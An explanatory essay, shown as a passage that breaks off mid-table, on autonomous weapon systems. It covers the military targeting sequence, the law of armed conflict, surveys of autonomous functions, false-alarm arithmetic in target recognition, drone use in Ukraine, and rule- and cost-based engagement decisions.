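# Autonomous military systems, from target detection to the decision to attack, and who answers for lethal decisions shared by humans and machines

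## The targeting sequence, the people in it and the law they apply

Autonomous military systems are machines and programs that carry out a military task without further human input once someone has activated them. These tasks range from holding a drone on course to picking out a vehicle and destroying it, and a system may be autonomous in some functions but not others. Examples include homing torpedoes, ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles, drones that circle over an area until they detect a radar and then dive on it, and software that ranks possible targets but leaves the attack to people.

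Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces American weapons with autonomous functions back to May 1943, when an air-dropped torpedo nicknamed Fido first used underwater microphones to home in on German submarines. Machines can now perform more of an attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed a flying munition called the V2U in February 2025 that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. Selecting a target means determining which particular object or person to attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. A weapon that can do both after activation, without further human intervention, is an autonomous weapon system, though governments still dispute which weapons fit that description. They have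 discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a drone is watching a road behind enemy lines and its camera picks up a lorry with what may be a rocket launcher on the back. Nobody had planned to attack this lorry, so militaries call the response dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, planners know of the target early enough to schedule the attack, typically in a cycle of three to four days. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers also call this targeting sequence the kill chain. Some of the people in it sit at the drone's controls, and others work in an air operations centre, the headquarters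 that runs the day's missions.

The sensor operator, who steers the camera, finds possible targets. Commanders have already decided where to look and which kinds of object matter, and for now the lorry is only a possible target. Watching takes a lot of labour. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof reported in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that a single video feed from one drone occupied at least three technicians.

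Fixing the lorry is mainly the analysts' job. They turn other sensors on it, compare the picture with intercepted signals and earlier reports, and establish what it is and where it is, precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or aircraft it is; and, if possible, what it is about to do. Italy entered a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), stating that positive identification in dynamic targeting belongs in the fix step. According to an analysis of operations in Afghanistan cited by Work, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those errors.

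While the analysts work, the sensor operator has to keep the lorry in view. This is called tracking, and it becomes difficult when, for example, the lorry drives under a bridge and two lorries come out. If the crew loses the track, the analysts may have to fix the target again, and sometimes the crew must first find it again.

The fourth step is called "target". Staff in the operations centre match a weapon to the lorry, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, and check the no-strike list, which names places and objects that forces must not attack. Some entries are listed for policy reasons, so hitting one does not always break the law. A legal adviser compares the plan with the law and with the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. Then someone with authority approves or refuses the attack. The joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, may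 delegate that power to the air commander, who may pass it down to the director of the operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division. For certain sensitive targets, the decision may go higher than the joint force commander. The Air Force notes that this step can be the longest of the six.

To engage, the centre sends an order to the shooter, the person who operates the chosen weapon. Doctrine requires that the shooter receive and understand the order, and calls for a further confirmation that the lorry is hostile. In a planned mission, however, the weapon's operator normally has authority to engage within the limits of the day's plan once the commander has approved it. After an attack, sensor operators film the result, and analysts assess whether it had the intended effect and whether to recommend another attack. Damage to civilians can be hard to see from the air, and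 Ekelhof notes that assessing it properly may require people on the ground.

In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone that detects the lorry can find and fix it almost at once, and its crew may be able to target and engage it without a lengthy approval. The sequence may have to fit into minutes, and the Air Force acknowledges that this speed means less thought about weapon settings and angles of attack, and a greater risk of collateral damage.

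### Decisions made before the lorry appears

All six steps fall within the fifth phase of a longer process. Ekelhof's article is the standard guide to that process for outsiders. She studied NATO's doctrine, attended targeting courses and wargames, and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. She complained that the public and many of those debating autonomous weapons treat targeting as the moment when a bomb goes off. In the process she describes, before the six phases begin, NATO's governing council decides that the alliance will intervene, sets political objectives and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots.

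| Phase | Who does the work or decides | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Joint force commander, with subordinate commanders | What the campaign must achieve, and under which restrictions |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff, working groups and a coordination board; the commander approves | Which targets go on the prioritised list |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons planners and collateral damage estimators | Which means suit each target, and what civilian harm to expect |
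| 4. Decision and assignment | Joint force commander | Final approval, and which part of the force takes which target |
| 5. Planning and execution | Component commanders, mission planners, operators | The detailed plan, then the steps from find to assess |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts and commanders' staffs | Whether the attacks worked and were lawful, and what to change |

In Phase 2, people make many decisions far from any weapon. Analysts first study an entire enemy system, such as air defences, to learn how its parts depend on each other. This can take many months. They then check that the intelligence on each candidate target is correct and current, and that attacking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. Air, land, sea and special forces nominate targets from those that pass. The nominations go to a board that includes legal and political advisers and representatives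 of the member states. The commander approves each nomination, rejects it or suspends it, for example because the intelligence is insufficient.

A Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work. Ekelhof does not vouch for the figure, and nobody seems to have measured it, but other testimony is broadly consistent with it. Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded US air forces in the opening weeks of the 2011 Libya campaign, said that a targeting centre outside her headquarters had developed about three quarters of her targets.

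The lorry on the road was not on any target list, but by the time the camera found it, commanders had already decided what kinds of vehicle were worth attacking, how much risk to civilians they would accept, which weapons would be in the air and who could approve an attack. Target selection is therefore spread over several stages and many people, and the shooter makes only the last choice. Ekelhof describes Western forces, mostly in planned operations, and leaves out self-defence, where a crew under fire has little or no time for this process. Her evidence cannot show how faithfully other armies follow a comparable process, or how faithfully NATO members would do so in a large war.

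### Degrees of autonomy, and the human's place in the loop

Paul Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, observed in 2014 that people use the word "autonomy" for three things: the complexity of a machine, the task it performs, and its relation to the person in charge of it.

Machines range from simple to complex. A tripwire or a toaster is automatic: it responds to one input with one simple mechanical action. A programmable thermostat is automated because it follows more elaborate written rules. Engineers sometimes reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves, whose behaviour nobody could predict just by reading the code. These categories have no sharp boundaries, and complexity is a poor guide to danger, since a landmine is about as simple as a toaster. Scharre makes the more useful point that "autonomous" means nothing until one names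 the task. The drone above the road, for example, may steer itself along its route while a person makes every decision about what to attack.

The "loop" terms describe the relation to the person in charge:

- With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits, and a person must approve each attack.
- With a human on the loop, the machine attacks without waiting, while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have modes of this kind, for raids too fast or too large for people to handle one missile at a time.
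- With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine is active. Scharre's example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives on any that meets its criteria. The person who launches it does not know which radar it will hit.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Scharre counts a pilot as in the loop when the pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile that nobody can recall, because a person chose the target. Officials use the phrase even more loosely. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told reporters that under the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, read the 2012 version of that directive and found no requirement for a human in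 the loop. It obliges commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement, and sets up a procedure for senior leaders to approve even fully autonomous weapons. A loop term therefore describes a person's formal role, which may not give that person real control.

A target profile is the stored description of a shape, heat pattern, radar signal or speed that a machine compares with what its sensors detect to pick out targets. Work describes American weapons that carry a library of approved targets and do not attack anything outside it. The software can raise a false alarm, for example by matching a farm lorry carrying pipes to a rocket launcher, or it can miss a real launcher. Unless designers improve the sensor or the software, they can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A looser match, for example, catches more launchers but also more farm lorries.

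People also make both errors. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

### The rules that bind an attacker

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, imposes three rules on anyone who plans, orders or carries out an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out in detail. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the core of these rules as binding custom.

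Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object becomes a military objective when it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The rocket launcher is a military objective, and a bread lorry, ordinarily a civilian object, can become one if soldiers start to carry ammunition in it. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them unable to fight.

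Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the law gives no formula for weighing, for example, the destruction of a launcher against harm to a family in the next house. The collateral damage estimate in phase 3 informs this judgement, but as Ekelhof stresses, it is uncertain, and the commander still has to weigh it.

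Precautions in attack are practical duties that put the other two rules into effect. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that minimise civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. These duties apply throughout the targeting process. An analyst who checks the lorry a second time is taking a precaution, and so is a planner who picks a smaller warhead. If a school bus pulls up alongside, the shooter may have to break off an attack that was lawful when the commander approved it.

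A weapons review comes before any of this. Article 36 of the same protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon and its expected use, so a weapon that passes can still be used in an unlawful attack. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. That figure may not be final, since Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a revised text in November.

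An unlawful attack can lead to both state responsibility and individual criminal liability. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If they violate the law, it must stop the violation and make reparation, even if no one can prove a particular soldier's guilt. To convict an individual, a court must establish what that person did and what was in his or her mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. A military commander can also be liable for crimes by subordinates that he or she knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish.

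The Pentagon's own policy covers people in both positions. It requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). However, carelessness is not necessarily a crime. Suppose the lorry was carrying pipes, and the analysts had skipped a check they could easily have made. The state has then probably breached its duty to take precautions and owes reparation to the driver's family. But if everyone in the sequence sincerely believed that the lorry was a launcher, there may be no one a court could convict of a war crime.

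## What machines do between detecting a target and assessing the damage

Machines can now do some of the work at every step of the targeting sequence, from searching for a target to assessing the damage. Few machines carry out the whole sequence, so researchers who survey these systems ask which functions each one performs and what role people play in them.

### Surveys of autonomous functions

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, catalogued 381 military systems from twelve countries for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Of these, 175 were armed and 195 unarmed, and the status of the other 11 was unclear. The survey sorts autonomous functions into five areas:

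- Mobility covers steering, following a vehicle or soldier, and taking off and landing. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 had some function of this kind. Most of those that supposedly navigated by themselves were following coordinates that a person had entered.
- Targeting covers the steps from identifying a target to, in some cases, attacking it. At least 154 systems had some autonomy here.
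- Intelligence means collecting and processing information that may have no direct link to an attack, such as the direction of sniper fire. At least 56 systems did this.
- Interoperability lets machines share information and work together, including in swarms.
- Health management lets a machine monitor its own condition, for instance its power supply.

Of the five areas, only targeting includes the use of force, but a fault in another can still get people killed. An expert interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN for its report *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent to fly 200 kilometres alone might develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

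The 154 targeting systems differed in how much they left to people. In 50, the software helped an operator, who decided whether to attack. Another 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and most of these defended ships, bases or vehicles against projectiles. For 31, mainly air defences, Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether the system could also attack on its own. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed, that passed information about targets to others. These counts describe a sample drawn from public sources, including company websites and YouTube videos, and leave out torpedoes, cruise missiles and other guided munitions.

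Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, had built a similar dataset a year earlier, after the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for data on weapons already in service. According to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), it covered 284 deployed weapon systems from the main manufacturers in five large arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany. Roff coded each system on about 20 variables, such as homing, navigation and target identification, mostly as present or absent.

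Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, describe how the variables combine into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum of 1. Self-mobility covers movement, navigation and homing. Self-direction covers identifying, ranking and acquiring targets. Self-determination covers the decision to engage, automatic sharing of information, setting or changing goals, and learning. Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, and few if any had self-determination capabilities. However, because the decision to engage shares an index with learning and goal-setting, a simple weapon that attacks without anyone's approval can still score low on self-determination. Roff also observed that developers were putting most of their new effort into communications and target identification, and later events in Ukraine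 have confirmed this.

Neither dataset recorded how often the functions fail, but both helped establish that autonomy belongs to particular functions, an idea official bodies have since taken up. The European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military equipment, calls for a common taxonomy based on "autonomy as a function". Armed forces would sort systems by mission, environment and the degree of autonomy in each task (supervised, collaborative or fully autonomous). The agency hopes that planners, manufacturers and regulators will then use the same terms, and that military machines will fit more easily into civilian traffic. SIPRI's scheme describes what existing systems do, whereas the agency's is meant to guide development and regulation. The agency's outline does not divide an attack into steps, so it does not distinguish software that recognises a lorry from software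 that selects one to destroy.

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that a fault in one component can cause faults in others, and that investigators may struggle to trace the cause afterwards. This is why a finer division of the machines' tasks matters. They propose a public database that would list each capability with its uses, programming methods and known risks.

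### Eight functions in one attack

Engineers usually divide automatic target recognition into three tasks: detecting an object, classifying it and tracking it. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the think tank CSIS, uses this division. In an attack, a person or machine must also establish that the object is hostile, rank it against others, select it, strike it and assess the result. The table treats each of these as a separate function, though a single program may perform several and a person may perform any of them.

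| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Usual method | Typical error | What the next function inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pictures, heat, radar echoes or sound | An alarm at a certain place | A signal threshold, or trained image recognition | False alarm from clutter; miss of a faint or hidden object | Harmless objects to classify; no trace of the missed one |
| Classification | The sensor data around the alarm | A type, such as tank or lorry, often with a score | Matching to a target profile, or trained image recognition | Confusion of similar types | A wrong label |
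| Identification as hostile | Type, position, friendly signals, intelligence | Friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown | Coded radio signals; rules about type, place and movement | A friend or civilian taken for an enemy | A protected object marked as a target |
| Tracking | A series of readings over time | Current position and likely course | Matching each new reading to the last | A jump to a neighbouring object | The right label on the wrong object |
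| Prioritisation | All tracked objects | A ranked list | Fixed criteria, such as speed or predicted point of impact | A harmless object near the top, a dangerous one near the bottom | A misleading order of choice |
| Selection | The ranked list and the commander's limits | One object or person to attack | A rule, or a person's choice | The wrong object, or one outside the limits | A wrong aim |
| Engagement | The selected target and its position | A shot, a release or a final dive | Guidance that corrects the weapon's course | A miss, or a hit on something nearby | Damage in an unplanned place |
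| Damage assessment | Pictures and signals from before and after | An estimate of the damage | Comparison of the two | A destroyed target counted as intact, or the reverse; unseen civilian harm | A needless second attack, or a false record |

Detection can be very simple. A landmine explodes when the weight on it falls within a set range. One sensor for the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, could distinguish water from everything else. That is enough to spot a boat on an empty sea, but someone still has to find out whether it is a patrol boat or a fishing boat.

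Classification software dates from the 1970s. The older kind relies on target profiles, typically recognising a tank by its shape and height, a submarine by its sound, and a missile by its speed or radio emissions. It cannot add new profiles after launch. This suits a weapon that stays close to its crew and faces only a few kinds of object. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, notes that sensor-triggered weapons have mostly been defensive systems of this sort, often fixed in place.

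For trained image recognition, developers train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, on many correctly labelled pictures. Training changes the settings until the network's answers match the labels. Early layers of the network respond to corners and contours, and later layers combine these into wheels, turrets and whole vehicles. The settings take the place of a handwritten target profile, but nobody can simply read them to find out what the network has learned. Developers can count its errors on test pictures, but they find it hard to predict how it will respond to scenes unlike those in its training.

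The network usually gives each label a score, and the system raises an alarm when a score passes a set threshold. A high score is weak evidence when the picture is unfamiliar. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite one experiment in which recognition software assigned labels with more than 99 per cent confidence to images that meant nothing to people, and another in which a change invisible to the human eye caused an image labelled "lion" to be relabelled "library". Human analysts also make mistakes, but rarely of this kind, so a commander used to judging analysts may not know when to distrust the software.

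Knowing an object's type does not establish which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use Soviet-designed tanks. Many aircraft and vehicles carry a device that marks them as friendly by answering a coded radio query, but one that does not reply may be civilian, or friendly with a broken device, rather than hostile. Some markings are much cruder. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes six Russian drones that recognised one another by the different colours of their wings.

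A weapon that works correctly can hit the wrong target if its operator misidentifies what is on the radar. Roff defined homing as a weapon's ability to direct itself to follow an identified target, and found that it was the earliest targeting technology. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* reports her suggestion that the person who fired on Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 may have misread the launcher's radar and mistaken the airliner for a military transport. If she is right, the missile followed the aircraft it was fired at, and better homing would not have prevented the deaths.

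Software can also make errors while tracking a target. Many drones in Ukraine use what developers call machine vision. The operator picks a target on the screen, and the software stores its image and keeps the drone pointed at it. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle chosen by its operator, then swerving into a pile of debris at the last moment because the software lost the target.

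A machine ranks targets by criteria that people have set in advance. Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, for example, estimates where an incoming missile will land, and may advise its crew to let the missile fall if it threatens nothing of value. Whether a machine should then wait, avoid the target or attack it is a separate choice. A ranking also hides uncertainty, because the label that put an object at the top of the list may be doubtful.

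Selection is harder to define. Conn reports Roff's complaint that nobody really knows whether "select", in the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, means anything more than "detect". Selection can also be split between people and software. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that in a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians, operators picked the general target area and software picked the final point of impact. Her account does not establish whether the operators meant to hit the station.

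Some weapons have engaged targets automatically for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, alongside the Aegis, the Patriot and the Harpy. In 2017, loitering munitions like the Harpy were the only offensive weapons known to select and attack targets on their own. People set each munition's area, flying time and target category before launch.

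Automation has helped less with establishing what an attack achieved. The American Triton surveillance drone can supply pictures for damage assessment, but images can leave the result unclear. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report, describes a strike by a Ukrainian drone called the Bumblebee on a warehouse where a Russian drone crew had apparently taken shelter. A second drone filmed the explosion against the outer wall, but it remained unclear whether any soldier had been hurt. Errors in target detection can also carry over into damage assessment. If software mistakes a farm lorry for a rocket launcher and then examines the wreck, it may record a launcher as destroyed.

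### Recognising an object and judging a person

Identifying an object as a tank nearly settles its legal status, because armies use tanks to fight. A lorry's status is harder to determine from its type, since one loaded with ammunition looks the same from above as one loaded with bread. A person's status is harder still, because their protection may depend on what they are doing at that moment, such as fighting or surrendering.

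The robotic sentry guns in the SIPRI survey could detect a human being but could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Only one, Samsung's since-retired SGR-A1, was known to recognise raised arms as surrender. Soldiers can also surrender in other ways, and an unconscious soldier cannot raise their arms. Boulanin and Verbruggen found no deployed system that could work out why a person was running, though they allow that sentry guns apply the principle of distinction crudely, because the guns ignore anything that does not match the target profile.

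Later software can label more kinds of objects. ZIR, a Ukrainian module that fits onto strike drones, can reportedly recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. It labels a figure as infantry if the figure resembles the infantry in its training images, so it might also give that label to a hunter with a rifle or to a medic, whom the law protects. Software that labels civilian cars could help count them before an attack, but a commander must weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, and the image doesn't show that advantage.

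Facial recognition is used to identify who someone is. Conn and colleagues distinguish a system that fires only at one particular person, a loitering munition that picks a known individual out of a public place, and a system that targets everyone with some characteristic, such as people wearing glasses. A correct match may still lead to an unlawful attack, for instance if the person has been wounded since the photograph was taken or is a civilian who has done nothing but speak for the enemy. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software in drones compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" a situation as an operator does. Better cameras and more training pictures will reduce wrong labels, but an attacker will still need other information to judge someone's conduct.

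### When most alarms are false

A detector with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an area holds 50 rocket launchers and 10,000 other objects, such as farm lorries, tractors and sheds. The detector finds 96 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else. It flags 48 launchers and 100 other objects, so only 32 per cent of its 148 alarms are correct, even though it classifies about 99 per cent of all the objects correctly.

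Now put 500 launchers in the area and change nothing else. The detector flags 480 launchers and the same 100 other objects, and 83 per cent of its alarms are right. In general:

share of right alarms = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + other objects × false-alarm rate)

A commander therefore needs more than a detection rate and a false-alarm rate to judge how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on how common targets are, which the commander may not know and which changes during a war. An army that destroys 450 of the 500 launchers moves from the second case to the first, where an alarm it previously had good reason to trust is probably false.

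With a stricter threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more launchers. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the detection rate to 80 per cent, the detector flags 40 of the original 50 launchers and 10 harmless objects. Four fifths of the alarms are correct, but the detector misses ten launchers instead of two. Unfamiliar surroundings can increase false alarms. If clutter raises the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent, the detector at its original threshold flags 500 harmless objects along with 48 launchers, and 9 per cent of the alarms are correct.

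Later functions may catch these errors. Suppose a classifier examines the 148 alarms from the first case and passes on 90 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the false alarms. About 43 launchers and 10 other objects remain, so 81 per cent of the candidates are genuine. This assumes, however, that the classifier can recognise the detector's errors. A farm lorry carrying pipes set off the alarm because it looks like a launcher, and it is likely to look like one to the classifier too. If half of the false alarms pass, 50 harmless objects remain alongside the 43 launchers, and fewer than half of the candidates are genuine. An analyst who checks the same blurred picture has the same difficulty. A second sensor helps only to the extent that its errors have different causes.

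The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If the detector alerts an analyst, 100 false alarms take up time and attention, and the analyst may start dismissing alarms without checking them. A weapon that attacked on every alarm would strike 100 farm lorries and sheds. The risk of false alarms also helps to explain why SIPRI found machine engagement mainly in defences against missiles and shells. Few harmless objects fly towards a ship at the speed of a missile, but many harmless lorries use the roads in wartime.

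### Target recognition in Ukraine

In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found machine learning for target recognition only in experiments, and thought it unlikely to be used in deployed weapons in the near future. By mid-2026 automatic target recognition was routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The paper adds that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, although Russia's V2U comes closest, but elsewhere it refers to Russia's "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard describes existing systems as having "task-level autonomy", by which he means tracking, assisted navigation, visual locking and guidance in the last part of the flight.

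Drones with AI functions have been a small share of all drones. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones. Some Russian drones are exceptions to the reliance on operators. Stepanenko cites a Ukrainian specialist's report that Russia was launching, in test groups of two to six, 30 to 50 drones a day that could detect, classify and select targets without an operator authorising the final strike. McAuliffe adds that V2Us from late 2025 carried no equipment for outside communication. If so, nobody could have corrected their choice of target in flight.

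Published figures on how well recognition works are hard to reconcile. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers, and reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Three months later, Stepanenko cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". He said that the cameras on small drones flown by video could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving targets, though guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Differences in cameras, aircraft and targets may account for part of the disagreement, as may manufacturers' interest in selling their products. Neither publication gives false-alarm rates from an independent test, so it is hard to judge how often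 the software is right at the ranges reported.

According to a much-quoted figure from CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, mostly because the drones no longer need constant manual control or a stable link. Ukrainian forces may also count a strike as a hit if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The figure measures only whether drones reach their assigned targets, so a strike on a house chosen by mistake would still count as a success.

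Jamming is the main reason for putting recognition software on board. Before the Bumblebee struck the warehouse, two other crews had tried with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming cut their links and brought the drones down. The Bumblebee's crew compared the camera picture with a digital map, confirmed the building and switched on the lock. The drone lost contact as it neared the ground but still hit the wall. According to the manufacturer's documents, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. After contact is lost, however, the operator cannot see that a lock has slipped, as it did with the Lancet-3, or that someone has walked into the picture.

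CSIS claims that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also names them among the most pressing challenges for target recognition. Both may be true of different decoys, since software can detect a subtle mismatch that a tired operator overlooks and still fail on a type absent from its training data. There is reason for caution, because the available footage shows Lancet-3s hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but Stepanenko found no footage of them attacking camouflaged targets.

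A 2011 review cited by SIPRI found that target recognition software was reliable in good weather against a plain background, but made many more false detections in bad weather and clutter. Fog, snow, darkness and dense towns still cause problems in Ukraine. One remedy is more varied training data, which developers lacked in 2017, partly because armies kept their recordings secret. The war has since produced plenty of footage, and Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of it. This should make the software better at recognising vehicles in Ukrainian fields and villages, but it may help much less in a desert or a large foreign city. Aerial footage also seldom shows who was in the vehicle.

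When the enemy changes its equipment, there is a gap before detection software can recognise it. The gap is relatively short for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones, helicopters and cruise missiles by their sound. Its developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone, and can then update every sensor remotely.

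## How a machine chooses between avoiding, waiting and attacking

A recognition program may report that a small boat heading for a warship is probably hostile. A person or another program must then decide what to do about it, and there are eight broad options:

- Ignore the boat, for instance because it will pass well clear of the ship.
- Keep watching, which improves the evidence but lets the boat come closer.
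- Warn it by radio, loudspeaker or searchlight. A fishing crew will probably turn away, but a crew that doesn't answer may simply have its radio off.
- Evade by turning or speeding up, which costs fuel and may interrupt the mission.
- Jam the boat's radio link, in case someone is steering it from a distance, or put out a decoy.
- Hand the decision over to a person, who needs time to take in the situation.
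- Attack.
- Break off an attack that has already started, if the weapon can still turn away or the gun can stop firing.

Some ships already carry software that chooses among several of these responses. The American Ship Self-Defense System merges data from different sensors and ranks the threats. According to the naval training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, it then recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires, jams, releases a decoy or a cloud of radar-reflecting chaff, or combines these. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on these weapons, requires a system to stop or ask the operator for further input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

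### Fixed rules, thresholds and expected costs

The simplest way to program the choice is to list conditions and attach a response to each. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes such a list. The weapon attacks if its orders already permit the attack, calls in a human operator if they neither permit nor forbid it, and holds fire if the law or the rules of engagement forbid it. If it detects hostile action, it fires back at the aggressor or the aggressor's "supporting structures". *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets more cautious rules for a language model that directs the machines at a checkpoint. The model must identify an unknown vehicle before escalating, try to calm the situation before using force, and do no more than keep watch if the driver's intent is ambiguous. An operator's instruction cannot override these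 rules.

Lawyers and commanders can read and check such rules in advance. But the checkpoint rules permit lethal force once sensor evidence has "confirmed" hostile intent, and someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rules can also conflict. The 2014 proposal has one rule for firing back and another for obeying the law of war, and a programmer must decide which prevails when shots come from the roof of a hospital.

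Under a threshold rule, a machine acts when a measurement passes a set value, so the evidence it requires is explicit. The Phalanx ship-defence gun works roughly this way. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its control system checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust. These tests do not identify who sent the object, and close-in guns seldom carry equipment to query whether an aircraft is friendly. Operators of air defences therefore generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system and mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

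A program that plans by expected loss lists the possible responses, multiplies the loss from each outcome by its probability, and picks the response with the lowest total. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) applies an equivalent method to benefits. Its simulated weapon ranks scenarios by expected utility, weighing the protection of its own side's forces against proportionality. The more weight it gives to protecting those forces, the more likely it is to fire. The machine derives the weights itself by running many simulated scenarios, so the commander no longer makes this judgement about the value of lives.

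Engineers can also weigh the possible outcomes in advance and give the machine only the resulting threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) does this for autonomous weapons with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. The best threshold depends on the values given to correct answers, misses and false alarms. The paper's example of a very serious error is mistaking a civilian for a legitimate target.

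### A worked example

Suppose an object is approaching a crewed ship, and let p be the probability that it is hostile. Attacking a harmless object costs 1,000, in units that express how bad the outcome would be. Failing to stop an attacker costs 100. Evading costs 2 and leaves 20 per cent of the danger. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that attacking a real enemy always stops it and costs nothing. The expected costs are:

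- attacking: 1,000 × (1 − p)
- waiting: 100 × p
- evading: 2 + 20 × p

If the ship can only attack or wait, attacking is better once p exceeds 0.91. If it can also evade, waiting is best when p is below 0.025, evading is best between 0.025 and 0.978, and attacking is best above 0.978.

| Probability that the object is hostile | Cost of attacking | Cost of waiting | Cost of evading | Best choice |
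|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 990 | 1 | 2.2 | Wait |
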